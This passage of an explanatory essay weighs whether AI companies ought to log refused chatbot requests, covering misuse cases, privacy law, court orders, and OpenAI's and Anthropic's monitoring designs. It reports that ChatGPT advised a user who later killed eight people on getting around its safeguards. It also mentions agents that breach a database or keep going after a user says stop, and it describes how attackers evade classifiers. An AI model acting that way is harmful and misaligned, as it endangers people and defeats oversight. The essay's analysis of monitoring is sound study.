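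OpenAI's cases add other kinds of victims. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published in October, describes Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operation recruited people in Latin America to do research for a fake organisation. OpenAI believes these recruits worked in good faith and did not know who was behind the operation. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in August, reports on a think tank that the banned accounts had promoted. Some researchers said the think tank had falsely presented them as affiliates.

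### How far the evidence goes

Most of this evidence comes from companies that want to keep the records. CyberScoop's coverage of the September report, for instance, relies on Anthropic's statement that it disrupted each operation. Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. The researchers' complaints support OpenAI's description of the think tank, and All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people in the Central African network. But outsiders can confirm that an operation existed without knowing whether refusals helped the company find it.

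The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. It does not report how many investigations that began with a refusal turned out to involve innocent users, such as chemists, so outsiders cannot judge how often the method is right. Some of the investigations also protect Anthropic's business. Several concern rival labs copying Claude's abilities, in one case through more than 151 million exchanges, and a refusal in these cases may reveal a competitor rather than a danger to the public.

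A more basic problem is that searching refusals is likely to find the least skilled attackers. Anthropic observes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, while more capable ones disguise what they are doing. The dating-app studio sent roughly 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, and the model stayed in character in almost all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, so a search of refusals would probably have missed the studio. But skilled users also make mistakes. The developers of the chikungunya platform knew about Anthropic's classifiers and had designed their service around them, yet a single blocked request exposed it.

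The cases also give limited support to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models, the rule that caused most of the trouble with customers. Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved less capable Claude models, which the rule does not cover. The lack of cases does not prove that the rule is unnecessary, because Fable was available for less than three months of the reporting period and its stronger safeguards may have discouraged attackers. The chikungunya platform is the best evidence for Anthropic's position, because its users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans. For the other cases, Anthropic has not shown that it needed more than its ordinary logs.

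## The case against keeping and studying refusals

Anthropic found the chikungunya platform through logs that also contain questions from people who meant no harm. Civil-liberties groups and privacy scholars want companies to keep far less of this material. Few of them discuss refusals separately from other chatbot conversations, but their objections apply to both. They sometimes apply more strongly to refusals, because the company may already have labeled the request as related to weapons or fraud, for example.

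### Questions as a form of thinking

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, wrote in December 2025 that people ask chatbots questions they "might never post publicly or even admit to another person". Its examples were how to get abortion pills, stay safe at a protest and escape an abusive relationship. EFF compared a chat thread to a handwritten diary.

TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a teenager who was suing several social media companies. He heard his father mention a possible settlement and asked ChatGPT what his father meant. The companies' lawyers later obtained his chat history.

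The legal scholar Neil Richards developed the theory behind this objection in *Intellectual Privacy* (2008). He argued that people need freedom from observation while they read and try out ideas, because an observer pushes them towards safe and conventional ones. Human rights law also gives thought special protection. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have joined, lets governments restrict expression for reasons such as national security, but not thought. How strongly it protects questions typed to a chatbot therefore depends largely on whether typing them counts as thinking or speaking. The treaty binds governments, so a company's log would raise the issue mainly when the state asked for it.

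In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist reaches a similar position without relying on a theory of thought. Usually only the user and the provider can see a prompt, so there is no audience for it to harm. Geist finds it hard to see how a prompt differs from a web search, a text message or an email, and argues that it should have the same privacy safeguards. He opposes laws that would make companies monitor chats, but accepts that companies need to watch for danger and escalate some cases, so his argument supports limiting logging rather than ending it.

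Defenders of logging can reply that a diary, unlike an AI system, can't give its owner anything. The Iranian user who asked Claude for surveillance tools wanted working software and would have used it on real people. That request is more like asking a locksmith to open a neighbour's door than writing about burglary.

This reply to the argument from freedom of thought is convincing for tasks but much weaker for questions. When a model declines to explain how a poison works, the user has only asked a question and has received nothing. Anthropic's refusal labels, such as "biological harm", identify the topic but not whether the user wanted to know something or have something made. A company that took the argument seriously could delete refused questions sooner than refused tasks, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes that distinction in its published retention rules.

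### A company's rules on a person's record

Refusals also depend on product decisions. Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August, so any surviving records from before then would still list as blocked some requests that the service now answers. A reader unaware of the change might mistake these records for signs of persistence.

Users can do little to check or contest such a record. The law professor Theodore Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that the public knows almost nothing about companies' criteria for referring conversations to the police, the number of referrals or the error rates. Geist's evidence of this secrecy, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, is that Canada's AI minister had to summon OpenAI executives to Ottawa to learn how their safety policies worked. Geist wants companies to publish their standards for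 escalating a case and yearly totals of what they disclose to the authorities.

The killings that prompted that meeting show the opposite problem with judging people by their refused requests. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, but she opened another. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises reports in *Mother Jones* that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had made and advised her on getting around its own safeguards. If those reports are accurate, a search limited to refusals would have missed some of the most alarming exchanges because the chatbot had failed to refuse.

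Companies can answer that they treat a refusal as a lead, which a reviewer can dismiss after reading the surrounding conversation. They could also store the version of the rule that caused each refusal, so a later reader would know that a broad filter was in use. Businesses keep notes on customers who break house rules, and few people would mistake those notes for a criminal record.

That answer works only while the record stays with people who know how the filter behaves. A detective or an opposing lawyer might receive only the label, the date and the text. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the lawyer Riana Pfefferkorn (2025) asked what OpenAI would do if a government sought the account behind prompts about protesting, abortion or lacking legal immigration status. A company may have logged such a prompt under a safety rule, but the government would want it for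 a different purpose.

### The New York Times case

Pfefferkorn wrote of user data and government requests, "If you keep it, they will come." Private litigants also seek this data, and they have obtained far more conversations than the police have.

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The Decoder reported that she saw reason to believe deletion could destroy evidence. EFF objected in June that OpenAI now had to store consumer conversations indefinitely, even those users had tried to delete, on a service with more than 300 million users. It argued that the court had relied on an unsupported claim that people who delete their chats are probably hiding copyright infringement.

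The duty to keep new conversations lasted about four months. The publishers and OpenAI agreed to end it, with exceptions, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The order is dated 9 October, but OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives 26 September as the end date. The Times was still demanding that OpenAI keep a set of data from April to September 2025, so a user who had deleted a conversation in July could not assume it was gone.

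In December 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers 20 million conversations. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* reported an order for 88 million more output logs. Christakis describes the combined 108 million as de-identified and belonging overwhelmingly to people not involved in the lawsuit. Removing names helps, but people often type identifying details into the conversation itself.

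This case supports the fear of reuse, but only by analogy. The publishers wanted evidence about copyrighted text in ChatGPT's answers, and the logs were ordinary output records, not a file of suspicious users. Wang's order still shows that a court can override a deletion schedule, so a company that promises to delete refusals after 30 days may be ordered to keep them.

### Warrants for prompts

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data was narrow. An undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent was trying to identify the administrator of several websites that distributed child abuse material. The administrator told the agent about some of his ChatGPT conversations, which had nothing to do with the crime. One prompt, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from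 *Star Trek*. In September 2025, the government obtained a warrant that identified the account by prompts like this one and ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect.

Pfefferkorn thought the warrant was properly limited, because an exact prompt together with long, specific answers was very unlikely to match the wrong person, but she worried about what might follow. In a "reverse" warrant, investigators start with a search term or a place and ask a company for everyone who matches. A request for everyone who searched for an address before a fire there might identify the arsonist, but could also identify party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

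Refusal logs could make it easier for a company to fulfil police requests that don't identify a particular account. A company that stores classifier labels could list the accounts whose requests its explosives filter blocked in the week before a bombing, without searching every conversation. The list would include novelists and chemistry students, and police would see that the company had labelled each person's request as dangerous. OpenAI's policy requires police to identify an account "unambiguously", which should exclude a request of this kind, but OpenAI could change that policy.

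Google's experience with geofence warrants, which cover all phones near a place at a certain time, gives some idea of how quickly a rare method can spread. After the company began complying with them, they grew to more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. Pfefferkorn (2026) recounts in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

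Government requests to OpenAI for user data have grown, but from a very low level. The company received 71 in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. TechSpot reports that in the second half of 2025 it disclosed data from more than 80 accounts, over four times as many as a year earlier. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the chance that police would obtain any one user's records this way was very small. The privacy groups' argument is about what the growing archive makes possible, which these figures neither prove nor refute.

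EFF asks companies to reduce the data that police can reach, fight bulk orders in court, warn users before handing over their records, and publish how many demands they receive. Those measures would still allow warrants like the one about Sherlock Holmes.

### Rulings on whether the law protects chats

American courts have not settled how much protection chatbot conversations have from police searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search, but the Supreme Court held in 1976 that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records kept by the bank. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In 2018, the court declined to extend it to months of phone location data. According to the Congressional Research Service, no federal court appeared, as of May 2026, to have decided which approach applies to chat histories.

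The Supreme Court moved further towards privacy on 29 June, when it ruled on a geofence warrant in *Chatrie v. United States*. It held that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone user's location from Google. The case involved only a few hours of data, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) explained that the justices left lower courts to decide whether the warrant gave enough protection.

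*Chatrie* helps chatbot users because it recognized a Google customer's right to privacy in data that Google held. But the 2018 *Carpenter* ruling relied partly on the fact that phones record location without any deliberate act by the owner, while a chatbot user chooses every word. A court could deny protection because of that difference, or it could decide that the words reveal more than a location does and protect them.

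The Stored Communications Act, which restricts when communications companies may disclose their customers' messages, may fill part of the gap. Pfefferkorn argued in March that prompts and answers are plainly contents of electronic communications under the act, so police need a warrant to get them. She noted that the agent in the Sherlock Holmes case had cited the act in his application, but acknowledged that he might have copied the wording from a template.

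The newest ruling makes her position less secure. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, in California, ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations in lawsuits that survivors, families and the British Columbia government have brought against OpenAI. The company had cited the Stored Communications Act in asking for the logs to be sealed, but CP24 reports that Corley found OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. She set the release for 8 December but held back conversations about explosives and other weapons.

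Corley was deciding whether to seal court papers, and OpenAI had the burden of proof. Her ruling does not establish that police can get chats without a warrant. But if other judges read the statute as she did, users would have to rely on the Constitution and on company policies, which differ. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police the content of chats, while xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, lists a subpoena as one acceptable form of legal process. EPIC supports a bill, the People-First Chatbot Act, that would bar companies from giving police access to chat logs without a warrant.

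Courts have also disagreed about chats that people use to prepare for litigation. Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work out possible defences. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read roughly 31 documents recording those exchanges. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy told users the company might disclose their data to third parties, including government regulators. He also quoted a January ruling in the copyright case that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations that they voluntarily give to an AI platform and that the platform "retains in the normal course of its business". On that reasoning, a company that routinely keeps chats weakens its users' claim to privacy.

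The same month, a judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT queries of a civil litigant who had no lawyer (Cleary Gottlieb, *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, 2026). *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts in Texas and New York also departed from Rakoff's approach in June. These decisions protect work that litigants do to prepare their own cases, but they do not create a general privilege for chatbot records. A refused question about a crime therefore still lacks the protection it would have had if the user had asked a lawyer.

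### What deletion would cost

Deleting the provider's copy would have made no difference in some of these disputes. FBI agents took Heppner's documents from his home. A Washington Post review, carried by the Daily Herald as *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, found a dozen court cases over two years that cited chatbot transcripts. In many of them, the transcripts came from users' own devices. A user whose phone still holds a refused request gains little if the AI company deletes its copy.

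Deletion can also destroy evidence that would help the user. If a thief used a company's stolen access key to make hacking requests that the AI refused, police might trace the requests to the company. Its best defence might then be a log whose times and network addresses pointed to somebody else. If police questioned a novelist about one violent prompt, she might want to show them her hundred earlier messages about the plot. Prosecutors could say she had edited her own copy, but they would have more trouble dismissing the provider's record.

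This concern applies to some current retention practices as well as to early deletion. Anthropic can keep classifier scores for years longer than the flagged text, so a user could face a suspicious score after the company has deleted the text that might explain it.

Victims also need records. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence, and a central issue is what ChatGPT said to a user who described herself as a minor with mental health problems. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law when it asked the judge to seal the logs. The province opposed sealing, and no person or body there had claimed a privacy interest. If OpenAI had deleted those conversations soon afterward, the families would have had much more trouble proving what the chatbot told her.

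EFF accepts that courts often order parties to keep evidence, but asks that the orders cover only relevant material. Such limits would protect most users, but no one could recover a conversation that the company deleted before anyone knew it mattered. Privacy advocates have to accept that loss in some cases. Their best argument is that very few people will ever need a log to clear their names, while everyone in the archive is exposed to its misuse.

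### Whether people stop asking lawful questions

EFF also warns that without privacy protections, people would hold back from using AI to learn, express themselves or seek help. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

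The legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined Wikipedia traffic in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). He chose 48 articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, using keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security had listed for monitoring social media. He then compared monthly views before and after the disclosures, from January 2012 to August 2014. His method, called an interrupted time series, fits a trend to each period and can be written in simplified form as:

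views = a + b × (month) + c × (after June 2013) + d × (months since June 2013)

Here a is the starting level and b is the monthly trend before the disclosures. The terms for c and d apply only after June 2013, so c measures any sudden jump or fall and d measures any change in the trend. Penney found an immediate fall in traffic and a lasting change in its trend, from rising to declining. The fall was roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure.

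Page views don't record why readers stayed away. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures and made the later fall look larger. Penney compared the articles with less sensitive ones to reduce this problem, but a bombing would affect articles about bombs more than articles about most other subjects.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined Google Trends data for 282 search terms in 11 countries and had people rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the US government. After June 2013, traffic for the terms with high ratings fell by about 2.2 percentage points. Outside the United States, searches on personally sensitive subjects also fell.

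Google Trends measures a term's relative popularity, not the number of searches, so the size of this effect is hard to compare with Penney's. Some users may also have taken the same questions to a search engine that kept fewer records, losing some convenience but still learning what they wanted to know. Together, the two studies make it likely that news of surveillance changes what some people look up, but it is uncertain how many people change their searches and for how long.

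Neither study tested what happens when a company keeps its own log, and EFF offers no comparable measurement for chatbots. The nearest evidence is opinion polling. *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026) reports an August 2025 Leger poll in which 83 percent of Canadians worried about their privacy in connection with AI, but that worry does not show that anyone held back a question.

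The growth of chatbot use is also weak evidence for defenders of logging that the practice does not deter sensitive questions, because a person can ask for more recipes and stop asking about abortion. Researchers could test for deterrence by counting such questions before and after a well-publicised event, such as the news that OpenAI staff had discussed Van Rootselaar's messages months before the shootings. The AI companies are in the best position to do the study, and could publish monthly totals by subject without releasing anyone's conversations.

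For now, many users may not know enough about logging to change what they ask. Mike Morgan, a partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan, told reporters that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would keep from a therapist "without realizing that it could end up in a defense expert's report". A user who doesn't realize this has no real chance to protect himself. But if companies explain their logs more clearly, as privacy groups ask, they may make more people cautious. Someone thinking about suicide who decides not to type the question would leave no record, but would also not see the number of a crisis line.

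## The case for keeping a warning signal but not the text

Most of the harms that privacy groups describe begin when a person reads what a user wrote, whether that person is a reviewer, a detective or an opposing lawyer. A compromise would be to let only software read the conversations and have it send the provider's staff a short warning, without the conversation itself, if it found a worrying pattern.

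The software would still need to keep some information between requests. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out that a system cannot otherwise detect behaviour over time, according to a Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). The dispute with business customers in 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic each to design a system that stores the full text where their staff cannot access it. Simpler designs discard the text and keep only a score, a code or a topic.

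### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Suppose a hospital gives its pharmacists a tool built on an OpenAI model, under zero data retention with Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's classifiers check each request as it arrives, as they already do for zero-retention customers. The prompts and answers then go into storage that the hospital controls. OpenAI's automated systems scan that storage for patterns across related requests, such as one account submitting the same blocked question in fifteen different wordings.

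When the systems find a pattern, the hospital receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only a category and a severity level, perhaps "biological, high", and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The hospital can look up the conversations in its own records. If it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can appeal and choose what information to share in support. OpenAI did not specify in its August announcement the period over which the systems compare requests.

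OpenAI has a second version for text stored on its own systems. In August, it said this text was encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff cannot copy. In the November version of its developer guide, OpenAI calls this arrangement Private Retention, but it does not specify who holds the keys and refers customers to an appendix of its technical white paper.

That arrangement bans human review but has a legal exception, which is hard to reconcile with the August promise. OpenAI's staff could obey a legal order to read a log only if someone could decrypt it. The exception may cover only suspected images of child abuse, but a hospital's lawyers would want written confirmation of that.

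### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system also reads text in the customer's storage, but it sends the warning to the customer. The automated checks cover a rolling window of traffic, so old requests drop out as new ones arrive. They look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials.

If they find something, they create a file called a Safety Case. It contains no prompts or answers, Pogorelec reports, and the customer's security team can fetch it from storage or feed it into its existing alert software. The team then looks up the conversations and decides what happened. In its September announcement, Anthropic described no way to contest a flag. A customer may not need one while its own staff make the decision, but it would need one if Anthropic restricted its access over a pattern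 the customer considered harmless.

It is unclear how long customers would keep the data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicted that Anthropic's 30-day requirement would still apply when the data was on customers' servers. The technology news site The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Both could be right if 30 days is a minimum. If it isn't, a bank could delete everything after a week, which would leave the software much less to compare.

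For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards instead of Anthropic, and the data stays within that company's environment. Customers also choose each protection separately. A company could store its own data and still leave Anthropic's human review switched on, so a hospital employee who hears that the hospital "has Enterprise Frontier Safeguards" can't tell from that who can read the conversations.

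The table compares the announced designs.

| | OpenAI, text in customer's storage | OpenAI, text in OpenAI's storage | Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's infrastructure | OpenAI's infrastructure | Customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer, under the August design | Customer, if the customer chooses this |
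| What the software analyses | Related requests | Related requests, which may include flagged content and a sample of other traffic | Traffic across sessions and accounts |
| Period | None announced | None announced | A rolling window, probably 30 days |
| What the provider's staff receive | Category and severity | Category and severity | No signal to Anthropic's staff announced |
| What the customer receives | Full alert | Full alert | Safety Case without prompts or answers |
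| Who reads the conversation after a flag | Customer | Customer | Customer, if it has turned off Anthropic's review |
| How a customer contests a flag | Appeals and chooses what to share | Appeals and chooses what to share | No route announced |
| Status in late November 2026 | In OpenAI's developer guide, for approved customers | In OpenAI's developer guide; OpenAI can impose it | Public beta for eligible organisations |

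### What customer-held keys protect

OpenAI already sells a service that lets large customers hold encryption keys. OpenAI generates a data key, which encrypts the customer's content. The customer keeps a master key, which encrypts the data key, in a key service from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. To read a stored conversation, OpenAI's system must send a request to the customer's key service to unlock the data key. The customer can log those requests and stop granting them.

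OpenAI warns customers that if they withdraw the key, their existing data becomes permanently inaccessible. A thief who copied the storage would get only encrypted text, and so would a court that ordered OpenAI to hand over the data.

Encryption protects the text much less while monitoring is running, because the software has to decrypt it for analysis. The DeepLearning.AI article distinguishes "Our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it". A key controls access to the text, but it can't allow a search for cyberattacks while preventing a search for union organising. That limit depends on what the software does after it gets the key.

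Moving the text to the customer also leaves open whether someone suing the AI company could obtain it. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its logs in the New York Times case, OpenAI said that zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. With customer-held storage, the data exists, and neither company had addressed the question, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. A litigant could also seek the data from the customer, who has both the text and the key.

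### Keeping only scores or hashes

A provider could avoid this problem by deleting the text and keeping the classifier's score. Anthropic already does something like this when it keeps safety results for customers whose text it doesn't store. Each entry might contain an account code, a time, a category and a score from 0 to 1.

The simplest way to use such a record is to count how many of an account's scores in the past month reached a threshold t:

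alerts = number of requests with score ≥ t

With t at 0.8, fifteen attempts at a blocked request would stand out. The Moscow procurement manager who was evading trade controls to buy goods probably would not, because each request looked mundane and might have scored 0.1. The provider could add up all the scores instead, but then a busy office worker who made 200 requests at 0.1 would look as suspicious as a persistent attacker who made 25 at 0.8, since both would total 20.

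A company that keeps only the scores also keeps the classifier's mistakes, because it cannot rescore deleted questions with a better classifier.

A provider could also keep a hash of a request instead of its text. The same text always gives the same hash, so the provider could notice when a dozen accounts send an identical request. Anthropic already uses short-lived hashes, but for speed. If a customer turns on prompt caching, Anthropic keeps hashed versions of prompts to check whether the customer has sent them before. Anthropic promises in its developer guide to delete them promptly when the caching period ends.

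An ordinary hash is of limited use for security because changing one comma in the text produces a completely different code. It would catch a spammer who pasted the same text everywhere, but not an attacker who reworded each attempt. Embeddings would catch some rewording, but they also reveal more, because software can sometimes reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding.

Hashes can also reveal the original text, because someone who guesses it can hash the guess and look for a match, as with hashed email addresses. Deleting the hashes within hours reduces this risk but also prevents AI companies from comparing requests over weeks, which they want to do. Short-lived hashes are therefore most useful against bursts of nearly identical requests, and only if the provider uses a type of hash that tolerates small changes in the text.

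### Clio and the grouping of conversations

Another design keeps the topics of requests but not the identities of users. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. It was mainly a research tool for learning how people used Claude, though Anthropic also used it for safety work.

Clio first used Claude to extract features of each conversation, such as its subject and language. Software then grouped similar conversations by comparing their embeddings. Claude wrote a title and short description for each group, under instructions to leave out personal details. It then arranged the groups into broader subjects that an analyst could browse. The system discarded groups that were too small, so that a description would not point to one person.

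Grouping refused requests would work well for repairing filters, since that doesn't require anyone's name. A company could learn, for example, that a filter had blocked thousands of questions for school projects.

Grouping works less well for finding attackers. A lone person planning something unusual would end up in a small group, which the system would discard, or go unnoticed in a large harmless one. Coordinated abuse is easier to find because it is repetitive. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had looked like a violation. Anthropic then removed the accounts, which required tracing the group back to its users. A company that wants to ban anyone has to keep the ability to do this, and the privacy of the design then depends on who may use it.

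Clio also started from the text of conversations. A provider could delete the text after grouping it, but could not then regroup old conversations when a new kind of attack appeared.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer systems leave it to the customer to read flagged conversations closely. This makes sense when the customer is the victim, such as when someone steals its access key and its security staff can cancel the key within minutes.

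The same is true when the AI system itself causes the trouble. Pogorelec gives the example of an AI agent (a model that acts on a user's behalf) exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. OpenAI mentions an agent that keeps going after a user tells it to stop. In both cases, the customer knows what the agent was supposed to do, but the AI company may not.

But some customers run the scheme themselves, as did the Istanbul company that built the election-manipulation platform and the studio behind the fake daters. A Safety Case about either one would have gone to colleagues of the people responsible. Those colleagues would also have controlled the text and the keys, and could have destroyed the evidence.

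Anthropic and OpenAI can reduce this risk by approving customers before they join, and neither of those businesses would be an obvious candidate for approval. But the companies learn little about a customer's own users by approving the customer. The covert platform for life scientists normally reached Claude through a zero-retention service, so a questionable user can gain access through a respectable customer's account.

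OpenAI's design handles this problem better, because OpenAI gets its own signal and can act without the customer's agreement. Anthropic's classifiers can still block individual requests. But Anthropic has announced only that flags go to the customer, so it is unclear how it would learn that a customer had ignored a serious flag.

OpenAI can also use Safety Retention to let its staff read a suspect customer's flagged content, but only after notifying the customer in writing. An honest company would probably welcome the chance to clear things up, but the notice would also give a dishonest one time to move its work elsewhere.

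Employees may object to customer review for a different reason. A nurse at the hospital might prefer to have her question about addiction treatment read by a stranger at an AI company than by someone on her employer's security team. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Scott DePasquale, who heads a group representing security chiefs at large banks, on the questions the group's members raised. One was "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". The AI company's staff may never be permitted to look, but the employer can set its own conditions for the nurse's colleagues.

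### How little a label reveals

Suppose OpenAI used ten categories and five levels of severity. There would be 50 possible labels, so one label could carry at most

log₂(10 × 5) ≈ 5.6 bits

of information. One letter picked at random from the alphabet carries about 4.7. A label that small can't reveal a patient's name or a client's secret, which is what makes the design attractive to hospitals and law firms. It also can't reveal why somebody asked.

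A vaccine company and a group trying to make a disease more dangerous could both trigger the label "biological, high" every day. OpenAI would know which customer each label came from and how often the labels arrived, and the vaccine company's reputation might be enough to clear it. A small research firm with no reputation would be harder to judge. OpenAI could cut it off and perhaps stop useful medical work, ignore the warnings, or ask to see the text. If the firm refused because of its own confidentiality duties, OpenAI could not tell that refusal from an attempt to hide something.

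This is the main drawback of the arrangement Gogia describes, in which the customer holds the case and the vendor holds the alert. He adds that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. A large bank already employs people who can investigate, but a ten-person software firm may receive a Safety Case and have nobody who knows what to do with it.

Filters may also be harder to improve. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not use the data in customers' storage to train its classifiers. That protects the vaccine company's research, but if a classifier wrongly flags the company every day, Anthropic's engineers can't study the examples unless the company shares them. The businesses with the most unusual legitimate questions are likely to be among the most reluctant to share them.

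Separate storage could also hide patterns that span customers. If someone spreads an attack over apps from three companies, each company's storage contains only part of it. A provider could compare the labels from all three, but labels such as "cyber, medium" are common enough that a match would mean little. OpenAI gives coordination across accounts as a reason for its system, but in August it did not explain how it would find coordination between customers whose text it stores separately.

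### Software that customers cannot inspect

A hospital that joins either programme gives its provider's software access to everything its pharmacists type. The hospital relies on the provider's promise that the software looks only for serious misuse and passes on only a label or a Safety Case. When the DeepLearning.AI article appeared, before Anthropic's public beta, neither company had published its specific criteria for calling something unsafe or an independent audit of its design. Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible but thinks the difficulty is verifying it.

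Engineers have some tools for keeping a warning signal without the text. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, that technical guarantees can be stronger and easier to audit than policies alone. Two of the techniques in the talk are confidential computing and remote attestation.

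Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor, where even the machine's operator should be unable to read the program's data. With remote attestation, the processor computes and signs a hash of the program. The hospital's key service can compare that hash with the hash of the version the hospital approved and unlock the text only if they match. This would prevent OpenAI from secretly substituting a program that copied conversations out of the protected area.

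The hash identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. Somebody the hospital trusts still has to examine the code, but a provider will be reluctant to publish detection rules that attackers could study. The most practical compromise seems to be for an independent auditor to read the code in private and publish the hash of the version it checked.

Updates make this harder because each one changes the software's hash, and a provider responding to a new attack overnight can't wait for a hundred banks to approve the new version. If customers approve updates automatically, they have to trust the provider again. Tetali lists software updates as an unsolved challenge, along with appeals, incidents and the question of which parts of the system a customer must trust. OpenAI did not commit to either technique in its August announcement, so the talk is best treated as a direction for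 research.

### Why consumers are left out

The nursing student who asks about painkillers on her phone gets none of these protections if she has an ordinary consumer account. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the new system doesn't change the data settings on ChatGPT's consumer plans. Anthropic's safeguards are also limited to eligible organisations.

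Few consumers rent cloud storage or manage encryption keys, and a consumer app has to store conversations anyway if users want to return to them. Consumers also have no security team to receive alerts. If the provider sent the full alert to the customer, it would go to the person who typed the request. A man asking how to track his former partner would learn that he had set off an alarm, and nobody else would read what he wrote.

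A consumer version would therefore need a different reviewer. The provider's staff could at first see only a category and severity, and a second, smaller team could open the conversation if the severity was high enough. Anthropic's controls on human review under its 30-day rule could be a model. Extending them to consumer accounts would not require customer-held storage, although staff could still read some of the text.

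Such a system would keep strangers from reading most users' conversations, but the text would remain on the company's servers, where a court could order its preservation or the police could obtain it with a warrant. To protect users from that too, the company would have to delete flagged conversations quickly or give up its ability to decrypt them. It would then have only a label to act on when someone's life might be in danger.

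## How much a refusal says about the person who asked

A company that holds only a label has to decide how much it can infer from that label about the person who asked. Defenders of monitoring and privacy groups disagree partly because they have different people in mind. Defenders can point to the chikungunya platform, where one blocked request led Anthropic to a hidden service. Critics can point to people like the nursing student who asked about painkillers. The log contains both kinds of people, so the value of a refusal as evidence depends on how many there are of each.

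The base rate is the share of requests or users that are actually malicious. Outsiders don't know it for any major chatbot. The companies can only estimate it, because an exact figure would have to include the attackers they missed.

### Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Reflection AI, describes one of the newest detectors. The detector is a small program that looks for harmful hacking requests and harmful help from a language model. It reads the model's internal calculations during a conversation and updates a score for harm with every word or part of a word. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled segments of conversations. They set the alarm level so that the program would flag at most 5 percent of the harmless conversations in a separate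 set.

On 6,282 new conversations, the detector flagged 94.1 percent of the harmful ones and 5.44 percent of the harmless ones. The paper's headline figure of 93.1 percent is the share of harmful segments flagged, not whole conversations. The detector also flagged 10.83 percent of harmless segments, so pairing the 93.1 percent with the 5 percent limit makes it look more accurate than it was.

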